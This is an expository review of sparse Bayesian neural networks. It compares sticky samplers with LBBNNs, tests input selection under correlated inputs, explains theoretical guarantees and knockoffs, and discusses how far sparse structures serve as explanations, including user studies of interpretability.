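For $\psi = 0.1$ and a slab with standard deviation 1, the average stop at zero lasts about 22.6 units of time. Without any data, a weight would reach zero $\psi\,p(0)$ times per unit of time on average. Multiplying this rate by the average length of a stop gives $1-\psi$, the share of time at zero that the prior requires. If the data favor a value far from zero, the weight seldom returns to zero, and its inclusion probability rises.

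The other sampler, the sticky Boomerang, moves along ellipses around a good solution found beforehand. Arnstad and colleagues tested both samplers on simulated linear regressions with 20 inputs, five of which had real effects. The samplers' inclusion probabilities mostly agreed, to within sampling error, with those from Gibbs sampling, an established method that works reliably on such problems. The researchers had no exact sampler to check against for networks.

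They then compared the samplers with an LBBNN that had the same prior. The table shows results for networks with 50 hidden nodes and a prior inclusion probability of 0.3. Errors are root mean squared errors, averaged over five different splits of the data. The dense sampler is NUTS, a standard method for posteriors without a spike.

| Data | Weights at zero, sticky samplers | Weights at zero, LBBNN | Error, dense sampler | Error, sticky samplers | Error, LBBNN |
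|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 64–67% | 86% | 2.86 | 2.97–2.98 | 3.27 |
| Concrete | 54–61% | 82% | 5.15 | 5.15–5.38 | 6.26 |
| Energy | 42–50% | 80% | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Yacht | 54–56% | 85% | 0.28 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.73 |

The LBBNN predicted worse than the sticky samplers on every dataset, and its greater sparsity isn't the whole reason. With a lower prior inclusion probability of 0.1, the samplers set 85–86% of the weights to zero on Boston Housing and still had an error of 3.07. In a network with three hidden layers, the LBBNN's error on the same data was 3.62, compared with 2.87–2.90 for the samplers.

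Results on simulated curves were more mixed. On a nearly flat curve with one sharp bump, a single run of the LBBNN was almost as accurate as the samplers (an error of 0.111 compared with 0.109), although it set more of its weights to zero (95% compared with 85–87%). On a curve that combined a slow and a fast oscillation, it did much worse, with an error of 0.177 compared with the samplers' 0.123–0.127. On data with a gap in the middle, the methods were about equal.

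### Are the variational probabilities accurate?

Arnstad and colleagues didn't compare inclusion probabilities weight by weight, but the sparsity figures give their average. This average equals the share of weights present, averaged over draws, and doesn't depend on the order of the hidden nodes. On the energy data it was about 0.20 for the LBBNN and 0.50–0.58 for the samplers, with a prior of 0.30. Under the samplers, the data therefore raised the average above the prior, while the LBBNN's average fell below it. If the samplers are roughly right, the LBBNN's inclusion probabilities were much too low on average.

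Independence probably explains part of this, because each uncertain weight then adds its own noise to the predictions, and switching the weight off is an easy way to remove that noise. The LBBNN's inclusion probabilities began between 0.97 and 0.99 on these datasets, so a sparse start can't be the cause.

Imperfect training may also have contributed. When Arnstad and colleagues tuned the noise level separately in a second version of the LBBNN, the larger network's predictions improved on every dataset, but its errors were still higher than the samplers'. Both versions used relaxed switches and had no flows or input-skip, so the results may not carry over to ISLaB.

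Even if its average probability is too low, the LBBNN could still give the highest probabilities to the most useful inputs. Nobody has tested this against a sampler in a network. Hubin and Storvik report that earlier studies of linear regression found the same kind of approximation reasonably precise but sometimes biased.

### How far to trust the samplers

To choose when to reverse, the samplers need an upper limit on how likely a reversal is over the next short interval, but for a neural network the limit they calculate isn't guaranteed to hold. Arnstad and colleagues detected no violations in the runs on curves and benchmark datasets, but they checked only the moments when the sampler proposed a reversal.

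The convergence test on Boston Housing started four runs of each sampler from different solutions. In the small network, all the samplers converged except the sticky Boomerang with a prior inclusion probability of 0.1, which explored the noise level slowly. In the larger network, the ZigZag runs agreed with each other but moved too slowly for a firm conclusion, and the Boomerang runs stayed near their starting points.

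These checks cover the test error and the estimated noise level, not the structure. Each run explores solutions near its starting one and can't be expected to reach several distant ones. Two runs could therefore produce the same predictions but quite different inclusion probabilities for a hidden weight, as in the example with two hidden nodes.

The computation required is another limitation. A run on a small network took about 30 minutes, and one on MNIST took about 16 hours. With the same number of gradient calculations, NUTS produced roughly 20 to 50 times as much independent information about the noise level as the dense ZigZag did.

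On MNIST, Arnstad and colleagues ran the samplers once per network, without an LBBNN for comparison, and didn't expect them to converge. The sticky ZigZag began from a pruned network with 91% of its weights at zero and ended with 98% at zero. Its accuracy was 98.0%, compared with 97.6% for the dense ZigZag and 98.4% for ordinary training. It is unknown how much of the final structure came from the pruned start.

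The sticky ZigZag kept 5% of the weights attached to pixels that are black in every training image, which matches the prior inclusion probability of 0.05. The dense network kept all of these weights, with values drawn from the prior.

Adding random noise to the test images means the black pixels are no longer black, and their leftover weights pass the noise on to the prediction. The sticky ZigZag was clearly more robust to this noise than the dense one, but ordinary training and the pruned starting network were more robust than either. In LeNet-5, a convolutional network, no first-layer weight belongs to a single pixel, and the two samplers were about equally robust.

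## Are the surviving inputs the right ones?

With real data, nobody knows which inputs should survive, and ten runs that agree may all be wrong in the same way. In a simulation, researchers choose which inputs determine the outcome, so they can count how often a method keeps those inputs and drops the others.

### Four inputs, one of them a near-copy

Høyheim and colleagues drew four inputs independently from a uniform distribution between −10 and 10. They then mixed the third with the first:

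$$x_3 = \varrho\,x_1 + (1-\varrho)\,u$$

Here $u$ is the original third input, and $\varrho$ is a mixing level of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. It is easy to misread this level as a correlation. Since $x_1$ and $u$ are independent and equally spread out, the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_3$ is

$$\frac{\varrho}{\sqrt{\varrho^2 + (1-\varrho)^2}}$$

which is 0.11 at level 0.1, 0.71 at level 0.5 and 0.99 at level 0.9.

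Only $x_1$ and $x_2$ affect the outcome. In the linear problem, each case has a score of $100 + x_1 + x_2$ plus a tiny amount of noise. In the curved problem, the score also includes $x_1x_2$, $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$. The outcome is 1 if the score is at or above the median and 0 otherwise. Each model was trained on 64,000 cases and tested on 8,000, and was run ten times with different seeds.

Every model kept $x_2$ and dropped $x_4$ in every run. The models differed mainly in how they treated $x_3$, which they should also have dropped. This table shows how many of the ten runs kept it:

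| Model | Linear, correlation 0.71 | Linear, 0.99 | Curved, 0.71 | Curved, 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISLaB, LRT | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| ISLaB, FLOW | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Linear Bayesian model, LRT | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Linear Bayesian model, FLOW | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| L1 network | 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

At lower correlations, the only mistake was one run of the L1 network on the curved problem.

On the linear problem, ISLaB usually kept two weights and the L1 network usually kept eight. Keeping $x_3$ typically added one weight to each. The L1 network therefore usually found the right inputs but connected them in a more complicated way than necessary.

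Høyheim and colleagues conclude that the L1 network has difficulty identifying the true inputs when correlations are higher, while ISLaB does not. Results on the curved problem support this at a correlation of 0.71, but at 0.99 both methods kept $x_3$ every time. On the linear problem at 0.71, ISLaB's FLOW variant did worse than the L1 network.

The comparison also depends on the cutoff for the L1 network. Each input has 81 possible connections, 20 into each of the four hidden layers and one to the output. An input counts as kept if even one of these is on an active path, so a cutoff above 0.005 might have removed $x_3$ in some of the six runs. Ten runs are also too few to measure a low error rate precisely. Even if all ten were error-free, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

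The settings may have helped ISLaB too, since Høyheim and colleagues chose different priors and starting values for the two problems. Someone with real data wouldn't know in advance which settings suited the problem.

### Why keep an input that adds nothing?

Once a model includes $x_1$, the only new information in $x_3$ is $u$, which is unrelated to the outcome. Yet at a correlation of 0.99, nearly every run on the linear problem kept $x_3$.

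The prior is one possible reason. Barbieri and colleagues point out that if the weights of $j$ near-copies have independent standard normal priors, their sum has a variance of $j$. The evidence for a model then depends strongly on how many near-copies it contains, even though the models are otherwise equivalent. On the linear problem, ISLaB's weights had a prior standard deviation of 2.5. A single weight of 10 has a log prior density $10^2/(2 \times 2.5^2) = 8$ nats lower than a weight of zero. Two weights of 5 lower the log prior density by only 4 nats in total, so the prior can favour splitting an effect between two copies.

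This probably didn't happen here. If $x_1$ and $x_3$ had equal weights, $u$ would affect the predictions enough to misclassify about 1.3% of cases. ISLaB's three-weight networks typically misclassified only 0.1%, which suggests that the weight of $x_3$ was less than a tenth of the weight of $x_2$. With so little sharing, the saving is too small to offset the 6.9-nat penalty for an extra weight at a prior inclusion probability of 0.001.

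More likely, training didn't find the best solution. This may also be why the FLOW variant kept $x_3$ at a correlation of 0.71. That variant trained for only 2,000 steps, while the linear Bayesian model with flows trained for 10,000 steps at the same learning rate and dropped $x_3$ every time. The linear model also started with lower inclusion probabilities, so the number of steps may not fully explain the difference.

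### Right inputs with poor predictions

On the curved problem, the linear Bayesian models selected exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$ in every run at correlations up to 0.71. But their predictions were correct only about 55% of the time, compared with 99.8% for ISLaB.

The linear models could find the right inputs because the boundary between the two outcomes is not centered at zero. It is an ellipse centered at $x_1 = x_2 = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, and cases outside it have outcome 1, so high values of either input go with outcome 1 a little more often than low values do. With 64,000 cases, even this weak trend is enough for a linear model to detect both inputs. Without the terms $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the score, the ellipse would be centered at zero and there would be no linear trend. A linear model could then not detect either input, although both would still determine the outcome.

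At a correlation of 0.99, the linear models swapped $x_1$ for $x_3$ in about half the runs, and their accuracy hardly changed.

Good accuracy and calibration on data like the training data don't rule out a redundant input. At the same correlation, ISLaB kept all three inputs in every run and was still right in 99.7% to 99.8% of cases. Its typical ECE was 0.004, the same as with uncorrelated inputs.

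### Twenty correlated inputs

Skaaret-Lund and colleagues ran a harder test, with 20 inputs and only 2,000 observations. The inputs were a mix of binary and continuous, and many were strongly correlated. Nine of the 20 affected a yes-or-no outcome. The models were logistic regressions, which are networks with a single node, so each input had one weight and one inclusion probability. The prior inclusion probability was 0.25, and the researchers selected inputs with the median probability model.

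They compared the LRT and FLOW variants with an algorithm that Carbonetto and Stephens published in 2012. The true positive rate is the share of the nine relevant inputs that a method keeps. The false positive rate is the share of the 11 irrelevant inputs that it keeps. These are averages over 100 fits:

| Method | True positive rate | False positive rate | Relevant inputs kept (of 9) | Irrelevant inputs kept (of 11) |
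|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbonetto and Stephens | 0.681 | 0.125 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| LRT | 0.838 | 0.084 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| FLOW | 0.972 | 0.074 | 8.7 | 0.8 |

Flows mainly helped the model find relevant inputs and had less effect on how many irrelevant ones it kept. According to Skaaret-Lund and colleagues, the improvement was especially clear among the first six inputs, many of which were highly correlated. They suggest that the improvement came from the flows' more flexible approximation. LRT and the 2012 algorithm both treat the weights as independent (a mean-field approximation). Carbonetto and Stephens themselves expected this to work well only when the inputs were independent or weakly correlated.

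LRT and the 2012 algorithm use the same family of distributions and differ mainly in how they search it, yet LRT's true positive rate was 0.157 higher. That gap is larger than the 0.134 between LRT and FLOW, so the choice of optimizer seems to have mattered at least as much as the flows.

All 100 fits used the same dataset, so the averages reflect randomness in training but don't show how the methods' choices would change with a new sample of 2,000 observations. They also don't show whether flows help with selection in networks with hidden layers. In the four-input simulation, which did have hidden layers, the FLOW variant of ISLaB was never better than LRT at dropping $x_3$, and it was worse at one correlation on the linear problem.

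### What the theorems guarantee

Most theoretical results for sparse Bayesian networks are about how close the predictions come to the true function, rather than which inputs the network keeps. Polson and Ročková (2018), in *Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning*, studied ReLU networks with a spike-and-slab prior. They assumed that each outcome is $f_0(x_i)$ plus normal noise, where $f_0$ is an unknown function of $p$ inputs with smoothness $\alpha$ (roughly, the number of derivatives it has). As the number of cases $n$ grows, the posterior puts almost all its probability on networks whose typical error is not much larger than

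$$\varepsilon_n = n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+p)}\,(\log n)^{\delta}, \qquad \delta > 1$$

Apart from the logarithm, no method can improve on this rate for all functions of that smoothness. Statisticians call this result posterior concentration.

The rate depends heavily on the number of inputs. If $\alpha = 2$ and we ignore the logarithm, halving the error takes 16 times as much data with four inputs and 4,096 times as much with 20. The proof requires the number of inputs to stay fixed as the data grow and $\alpha$ to be smaller than $p$.

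Polson and Ročková's first theorem assumes that the modeler knows $\alpha$ and uses it to set the network's width and number of weights. Their second theorem uses priors on both quantities instead and gives the same rate. They also prove that the posterior probability of a network much larger than necessary goes to zero.

A network can satisfy all of this and still keep the wrong inputs. For example, it can give the irrelevant input $x_4$ a weight so small that its predictions change by less than $\varepsilon_n$, and still be close enough to $f_0$ to count as a success. Exact copies of an input cause a more basic problem, because the theorems measure error only at the observed inputs, where a function of $x_1$ and the same function of its copy are identical.

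These theorems are about the exact posterior. Bai, Song and Cheng (2020), in *Efficient Variational Inference for Sparse Deep Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, proved a similar result for a variational approximation with independent weights, the kind that LBBNNs use. They measured error by the squared Hellinger distance,

$$d^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - \exp\left(-\frac{(f_\theta(x) - f_0(x))^2}{8\sigma^2}\right)\right]$$

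where $f_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the prediction is always off by one $\sigma$, this equals 0.12. The bound on the distance has three parts: the error from having limited data, the error from replacing the posterior with a simpler distribution, and the error from representing $f_0$ with a sparse network.

Bai and colleagues assume that the inputs are independent and uniform, which rules out the correlated inputs that make selection difficult. They also assume that the modeler knows $\sigma$ and that all hidden layers have the same width. Their theorem uses a prior inclusion probability smaller than one divided by the number of weights. For a network of 1,544 weights, this is less than 0.00065, whereas ISLaB used 0.01 or 0.05 on the curved problem. Bai and colleagues caution that their choice has a theoretical justification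 only as the sample size goes to infinity. They report that their method also selected the right inputs in experiments on networks with several hidden layers, but this finding is not part of the theorem.

The theorem of Bai and colleagues also describes the best approximation in the family, which training may not find. *Convergence Rates of Variational Inference in Sparse Deep Learning* (2019) proves a related result, that sparse variational approximations are nearly optimal for smooth functions, but leaves open whether practical algorithms reach the global optimum. Poor optimization probably explains at least some of the mistakes in the four-input simulation.

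*Consistent Sparse Deep Learning* (Sun, Song and Liang, 2021) addresses whether the right weights and inputs are selected. It gives each weight a prior that mixes two normal distributions, one very narrow and one wide, and defines the true network as the sparsest one that approximates $f_0$ closely enough. Under the paper's conditions, as the data grow, the inclusion probabilities approach 1 for weights in that network and 0 for all others. Keeping only the weights with inclusion probabilities above one half then recovers the true structure, including the right inputs, with probability approaching 1.

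The theorem's crucial condition is identifiability, which means that any network that predicts almost as well as the true one must have essentially the same structure, apart from changes such as reordering the hidden nodes. Exact copies of an input violate this condition because a network can use either copy. Near-copies may satisfy it in the limit but still require a very large sample to tell apart. The theorem also concerns the exact posterior, so it doesn't guarantee that the inclusion probabilities from an LBBNN will converge in the same way.

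### Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs

Knockoffs are guaranteed to control the false discovery rate even when data are limited. This rate is the expected share of irrelevant inputs among those selected. An input is irrelevant if it adds no information about the outcome once all the other inputs are known. By this definition, $x_3$ is irrelevant in the four-input simulation even though it is correlated with the outcome.

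Barber and Candès introduced knockoffs for linear regression in 2015, and later work extended them to almost any model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Create an artificial partner, called a knockoff, for each input without using the outcome. Swapping any inputs with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the inputs and knockoffs unchanged.
2. Train a model on the inputs and knockoffs together.
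3. Give each input a score $W_j$ that is positive if the model relies more on the input and negative if it relies more on the knockoff.
4. Keep the inputs whose scores are at least $t$, where $t$ is the smallest positive threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \leq -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \geq t\}} \leq q$$

The number $q$ is the highest false discovery rate the user will accept. An irrelevant input is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many large positive scores are due to chance. If 20 inputs score at least $t$ and three score $-t$ or less, the ratio is (1 + 3)/20 = 0.2, which is just low enough for $q = 0.2$.

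DeepPINK, which Lu, Fan and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies this procedure to neural networks. Each input and its knockoff enter the network through a shared node, with a separate weight for each. The later layers are the same for both, so their importance can differ only through those two weights. DeepPINK measures the importance of each by multiplying its weight by the product of the later weight matrices. The score $W_j$ is the squared importance of the input minus that of the knockoff.

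The false discovery rate is guaranteed to stay at or below $q$ even if the network predicts poorly or its training doesn't find the best solution, though a poor network usually finds fewer relevant inputs. In the 20-input simulation, about 9% of the inputs that the FLOW variant kept were irrelevant, but that method doesn't guarantee a similar rate on other data.

Knockoffs instead require the user to know the joint distribution of the inputs. DeepPINK assumes this distribution is normal. Later methods such as *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) and KnockoffGAN (2019) use neural networks to generate knockoffs for more complicated data. If the user has to estimate the distribution, the guarantee holds only approximately.

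Knockoffs also do not guarantee that the procedure will find the relevant inputs. Because of the 1 in the numerator, any selection it makes must contain at least five inputs when $q = 0.2$ and at least ten when $q = 0.1$. It would therefore select nothing in the four-input simulation at either level.

Nearly identical inputs cause problems here too. If $x_1$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.99, a valid knockoff of $x_1$ must have a correlation of at least 0.97 with $x_1$. The network can hardly distinguish $x_1$ from its knockoff, so the procedure will often leave out $x_1$. Leaving out $x_1$ is a mistake, but a more cautious one than keeping $x_3$.

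### An input that predicts and an input that causes

Suppose a model of the linear problem uses $x_2$ and $x_3$ but not $x_1$. If $x_3$ has a correlation of 0.99 with $x_1$, the model would still be right about 97% of the time. But changing $x_3$ has no effect on the outcome. For example, when $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = -1$ and $x_3 = 1.8$, the outcome is 1. If someone changes only $x_3$, to −8, the outcome remains 1, but the model now predicts 0.

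Here we know $x_1$ is a cause because Høyheim and colleagues built the simulation that way. A sparse network trained on real data can't establish that an input is a cause, even if it predicts very well. If $x_1$ were missing from the dataset, $x_3$ would provide information that no other input had. A good selection method should then keep $x_3$, and it would count as a true discovery under the knockoff procedure, although changing it would still not affect the outcome.

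In the mouse protein data, each class is a combination of genotype, training and drug treatment. Any of these may have changed the protein levels, but the protein levels can't have caused them, so causation largely runs from the class to the inputs.

Høyheim and colleagues reasonably suggest that their diagrams can help researchers choose proteins for further study. But a protein's absence from the diagram doesn't show that it was unaffected, since the network may have dropped it because another protein provided the same information about the class. To find out whether a protein influences learning, researchers would have to change its level in some mice and compare them with others.

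## Can the surviving structure be read as a global explanation?

A sparse network supports one firm statement about all possible cases, which is that changing an input with no active path to the output never changes the sparse model's predictions. This holds even for patients or pictures unlike any in the training data, which no amount of testing on examples could establish.

### Why a missing path means zero effect

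Suppose an input $x_k$ with no active path changes while all other inputs stay fixed. A node is reachable if a chain of surviving weights leads from $x_k$ to it.

1. An unreachable node in the first hidden layer has no surviving weight from $x_k$, so its value doesn't change.
2. An unreachable node in the next layer can have surviving weights only from unreachable nodes and from other inputs. None of these change, so its value doesn't change either. The same argument applies to each later layer.
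3. The output is unreachable, because $x_k$ has no active path. The prediction therefore stays the same.

The proof doesn't depend on the activation function or on the values of the remaining weights, so it also applies to networks sparsified by magnitude pruning or an L1 penalty. It can rule out most inputs. On the face photographs, ISLaB typically kept 24 weights, each attached to one pixel, so at least 2,280 of the 2,304 pixels had no effect on any prediction.

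An input can have active paths and still have no effect on the output. Suppose $x$ reaches the output through $\max(0, x)$ with weight 1, through $\max(0, -x)$ with weight −1, and directly with weight −1. The three contributions sum to zero for every value of $x$. Exact cancellation is unlikely in a trained network, but paths can nearly cancel, and a ReLU node may stay at zero in every realistic case.

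The guarantee also concerns changes to one input with the others held fixed. A lending model that doesn't use postcodes can still give lower average scores in some postcodes if it uses income and incomes differ by postcode.

### The drawing leaves out the full model

The full model can use inputs that the drawing omits, such as x5 in the raisin example. Anyone who presents the drawing as an explanation should therefore use the sparse model to make the predictions. Even if the two models are similarly accurate, their predictions can differ. If both are right 96.5% of the time but never get the same case wrong, they disagree on 7% of cases.

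Høyheim and colleagues' diagrams of their global explanations can encourage this confusion because each line represents a weight in the sparse model, but the number beside it is that weight's inclusion probability in the full model.

### A high inclusion probability can go with a tiny effect

An inclusion probability measures the evidence that a weight is needed, which depends on both the amount of data and the size of the effect. For example, a linear regression might have standardized inputs, noise with a standard deviation of 1, a prior inclusion probability of 0.01 and a prior standard deviation of 1. An input with coefficient $b$ would then improve the log-likelihood of $n$ cases by about $nb^2/2$ nats.

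| Coefficient | Cases | Gain in fit | Inclusion probability | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 64,000 | 29 nats | almost 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 6 nats | 0.39 | 20% |

The median probability model keeps the first input, which hardly matters for prediction, and drops the second, which matters a lot.

The size of a weight is a better guide to importance if the inputs have the same scale, but it works much less well in a dense model. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept most of a trained network as it was and replaced only its final layer with a sparse linear one. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the new layer could use as few as 20 to 30 internal features per class instead of 2,048 with little loss of accuracy. They then tested each model using only the features with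 the largest weights (ten per class for ImageNet, five for a task of judging whether a sentence is positive or negative), and again using only the rest:

| Final layer | All features | Largest weights only | The rest only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Sentiment, dense | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Sentiment, sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

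Guessing gives 50% accuracy on the sentiment task, so inspecting the dense model's five largest weights would have revealed almost nothing about how it produced its answers. In the sparse model, the five largest weights accounted for all of the accuracy.

### One graph, two directions

In a linear network with one output, the sign of a weight shows whether raising an input raises or lowers the output. With a hidden layer, the direction can depend on the case. Consider a network with four weights:

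$$h = \max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = 3h + 0.5x_2$$

| Case $(x_1, x_2)$ | $h$ | $y$ | Slope on $x_1$ | Slope on $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3.5 | 6 | −2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first case the hidden node is on, so $y = 3(2x_1 - x_2) + 0.5x_2 = 6x_1 - 2.5x_2$, and raising $x_2$ lowers the output. In the second case the node is off and $y = 0.5x_2$, so raising $x_2$ raises the output. The graph is the same in both cases and correctly shows that the network uses both inputs, but small changes to $x_1$ do not affect the output in the second case.

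If the graph also showed the signs of the weights, readers could sometimes tell whether raising an input raises or lowers the output. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease as their input increases, so readers could multiply the signs along each path from an input to the output. If all the products are positive, raising the input can never lower the output. Here the only path from $x_1$ has a positive product, so raising $x_1$ can only raise $y$ or leave it unchanged. The two paths from $x_2$ have opposite signs, so the graph alone doesn't determine whether raising $x_2$ raises or lowers $y$.

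### Exact explanations of single predictions

Høyheim and colleagues describe their local explanations as exact. In the same example, this means that the network's output equals $6x_1 - 2.5x_2$ near (1, 1).

Høyheim and colleagues prove that this works for any ReLU network. For a given case, each hidden node either outputs zero or passes on its sum unchanged. Provided no sum is exactly zero, a small enough change in the inputs won't switch any node on or off. Within that region, every layer is linear, and so is the whole network:

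$$\zeta(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

Here $\zeta$ is the output before any conversion to a probability. The coefficients $\beta_j$ are the slopes of the output with respect to the inputs, so one can compute them from the gradient without fitting a second model. If all of LIME's samples come from the same region, its estimates approach these coefficients as the number of samples grows.

The proof requires neither sparsity nor a Bayesian model. Høyheim and colleagues note that Sudjianto and others had already used local linear formulas to explain ReLU networks in 2020. Sparsity leaves fewer coefficients to read, since every input without an active path has a coefficient of zero. The Bayesian part adds credible intervals, which are found by drawing the remaining weights many times from the approximate posterior, recalculating the coefficients for each draw, and reporting the range that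 contains the middle 95% of each coefficient's values.

These intervals are too narrow because they ignore uncertainty about the structure, since every draw uses the structure of the median probability model. An input whose only connection had an inclusion probability of 0.49, just below the model's cutoff of 0.5, gets a coefficient of exactly zero in every draw, so its interval doesn't show that the connection was nearly included.

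The region where the formula holds can also be tiny. At (0.51, 1), the slope on $x_2$ is −2.5, but it changes to +0.5 once $x_2$ exceeds 1.02. If the weight of 2 were uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the hidden node would be on in about 53% of draws, so the slope would be −2.5 in those draws and +0.5 in the rest. Høyheim and colleagues calculate the main coefficients from the average weights, which gives −2.5, though the interval would include both values.

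For larger changes, integrated gradients is often more useful. It follows a straight line from a baseline case to the case being explained, averages the slope for each input along the line, and multiplies that average by the change in the input. Høyheim and colleagues show that the result equals their local coefficient times the change if the whole line stays in one region, which they call a restrictive assumption. The line from (0, 1) to (1, 1) crosses a boundary halfway. The slope on $x_1$ is 0 for the first half and 6 for the second, so integrated gradients gives 3, which is how much $y$ rises, while the local coefficient times the change gives 6. The local coefficient describes small changes near a case, so it is the wrong measure for a doctor who wants to compare a patient with a typical healthy person.

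The study also used different networks for its global and local explanations. Those in the global experiments had sigmoid activations, whose slope changes continuously, so no linear formula is exact in any region. For the local explanations, Høyheim and colleagues trained separate ReLU networks. This doesn't matter for the breast cancer, mouse protein and face networks, because no hidden layers survived in them and the weights are the coefficients for every input. But for the digits, the exact local explanations don't describe the networks whose accuracy and calibration the study reports in its main comparison.

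The local explanations are as expected. On the simulated linear problem, three cases had the same coefficients. On the abalone data, the coefficient for meat weight differed between animals with 8, 10 and 11 rings, because different hidden nodes were active. In the digit network, the pixels in the top stroke of a 7 counted in favor of a 7 and against a 4, since fours rarely have ink there. Høyheim and colleagues add that these coefficients don't show how inputs interact inside the network, and recommend reading them alongside the graph.

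### Mouths, sixes and proteins

Høyheim and colleagues map the pixels a FLOW network uses to recognize each expression in the face photographs. The pixels for "happy" lie around the mouth, which they find reasonable because people look there too. The map probably shows what the sparse model uses, but these networks were right only about 58% of the time, so a sensible-looking map is little evidence that a model works well.

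The maps for the digit 6 show that the LRT and FLOW networks don't use the edges of the image. This tells us little, because the outermost pixels are black in nearly every image and a sparse method would normally drop them. Both networks also use the lower left of the digit, where a 6 has ink, and the upper right, where it usually doesn't, which is more interesting. However, Høyheim and colleagues judge this by eye and don't measure how much the two maps overlap or how much either differs from the maps for other digits.

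A simple test would be to show people the ten maps without labels and ask them to match each one to a digit. Guessing would give one correct match on average. Including fake maps, with the same number of pixels placed at random near the center, would help show whether people find those just as convincing.

The mouse protein diagram is more informative than the pixel maps because one can follow each connection. A typical FLOW network had about 98 weights for eight classes, or about 12 per class, and was linear. Høyheim and colleagues point out that one can therefore tell whether a protein counts for or against a class. This is true of the class's score but not always of its probability, which usually depends on the scores of all the classes. If more of a protein adds 1 to the score for class 1 and 2 to the score for class 5, its weight for class 1 is positive, but class 1 becomes less likely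 relative to class 5. The dataset comes from a 2015 study that had identified proteins critical to learning, so Høyheim and colleagues could have compared their selected proteins with that study's, but they don't report doing so.

Better evidence would be an explanation that leads someone to predict something unexpected about a model, followed by a test that confirms the prediction. Wong and colleagues did this with a language model that flags toxic comments. Other researchers had retrained it to stop treating mentions of religions and other identity groups as signs of toxicity. A sparse final layer made it easy to see that the retrained model treated such words as strong evidence that a comment was harmless. Wong and colleagues therefore added "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the model had flagged correctly, and it then classified 74% of them as harmless. With its original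 dense final layer, the model made the same mistake in 62% of cases, although inspecting that layer hadn't made the problem obvious.

### What people can do with a sparse model

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) calls a model simulatable if a person can look at all of it and work out its output for a given input, and decomposable if a person can analyze each part separately. A breast cancer network with four weights is both. A linear network with 140 weights is still decomposable, but calculating its output by hand would be tedious. ISLaB's digit networks are neither, because they have hidden layers and around 900 to 1,200 weights. The pixel maps are easier to read only because they leave out the routes through the network and the size of each weight.

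Researchers can test simulatability directly. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), participants ran small decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks by hand, then worked out the output again for a slightly changed input.

Wong and colleagues used a less demanding test. They showed people pictures of five features that an image classifier used to identify a class, along with each feature's weight but not the class name. The participants then chose which of three photographs the model would consider most likely to belong to that class. They were right 63% of the time when the model's final layer was sparse and 36% when it was dense, compared with 33% for random guessing. This is good evidence that sparsity can help, because participants couldn't guess from the class name. But only the final layer was sparse. The features came from an ordinary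 dense network, and participants had to rely on computer-generated pictures to see what each one detected.

Wong and colleagues also tested photographs that the model had misclassified. They showed people the main feature behind each wrong answer, again without naming any classes. People thought the feature matched the photograph 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature, so they could often see what had misled the model.

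Being able to predict a model's output doesn't necessarily help people make better decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants either saw its coefficients or didn't. Everyone saw the same main test apartments and the same rounded predictions for them, so only the presentation of the model differed.

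As expected, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model as a black box, even though doing so would have improved their estimates. People who saw the coefficients of the eight-feature model were worst at predicting its output. Eight coefficients were apparently enough to overwhelm them, which suggests that ordinary users would struggle to follow a graph with hundreds of weights.

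Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at catching a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, participants who could see this coefficient corrected the price less than those who couldn't. The difference almost disappeared when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual, so the extra detail had probably distracted them. The participants were members of the public, and statisticians might have done better.

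*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing maps like the ones for digits and faces. Its 200 participants saw curves and were asked to predict how a simulated AI would classify each one. The AI's classification depended on whether a short section of the curve contained a peak or a valley. Highlighting showed participants where this section was, but not which shape led to which class.

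| Overlap between highlighting and the true section | Average accuracy of people's predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 85% | 63% |
| 70% | 54% |
| 55% | 53% |

Even with perfect highlighting, some people predicted the AI's answers very well while others did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, and only 14 of 51 could describe the rule. Knowing which parts of an image the AI used was not enough for most people to understand how it used them. A pixel map from a sparse network has the same limitation, even if it marks exactly the right pixels. People's ratings of the explanations were related to how well they predicted the answers only when the highlighting was perfect, so asking users whether a picture makes sense to them is not a reliable test.

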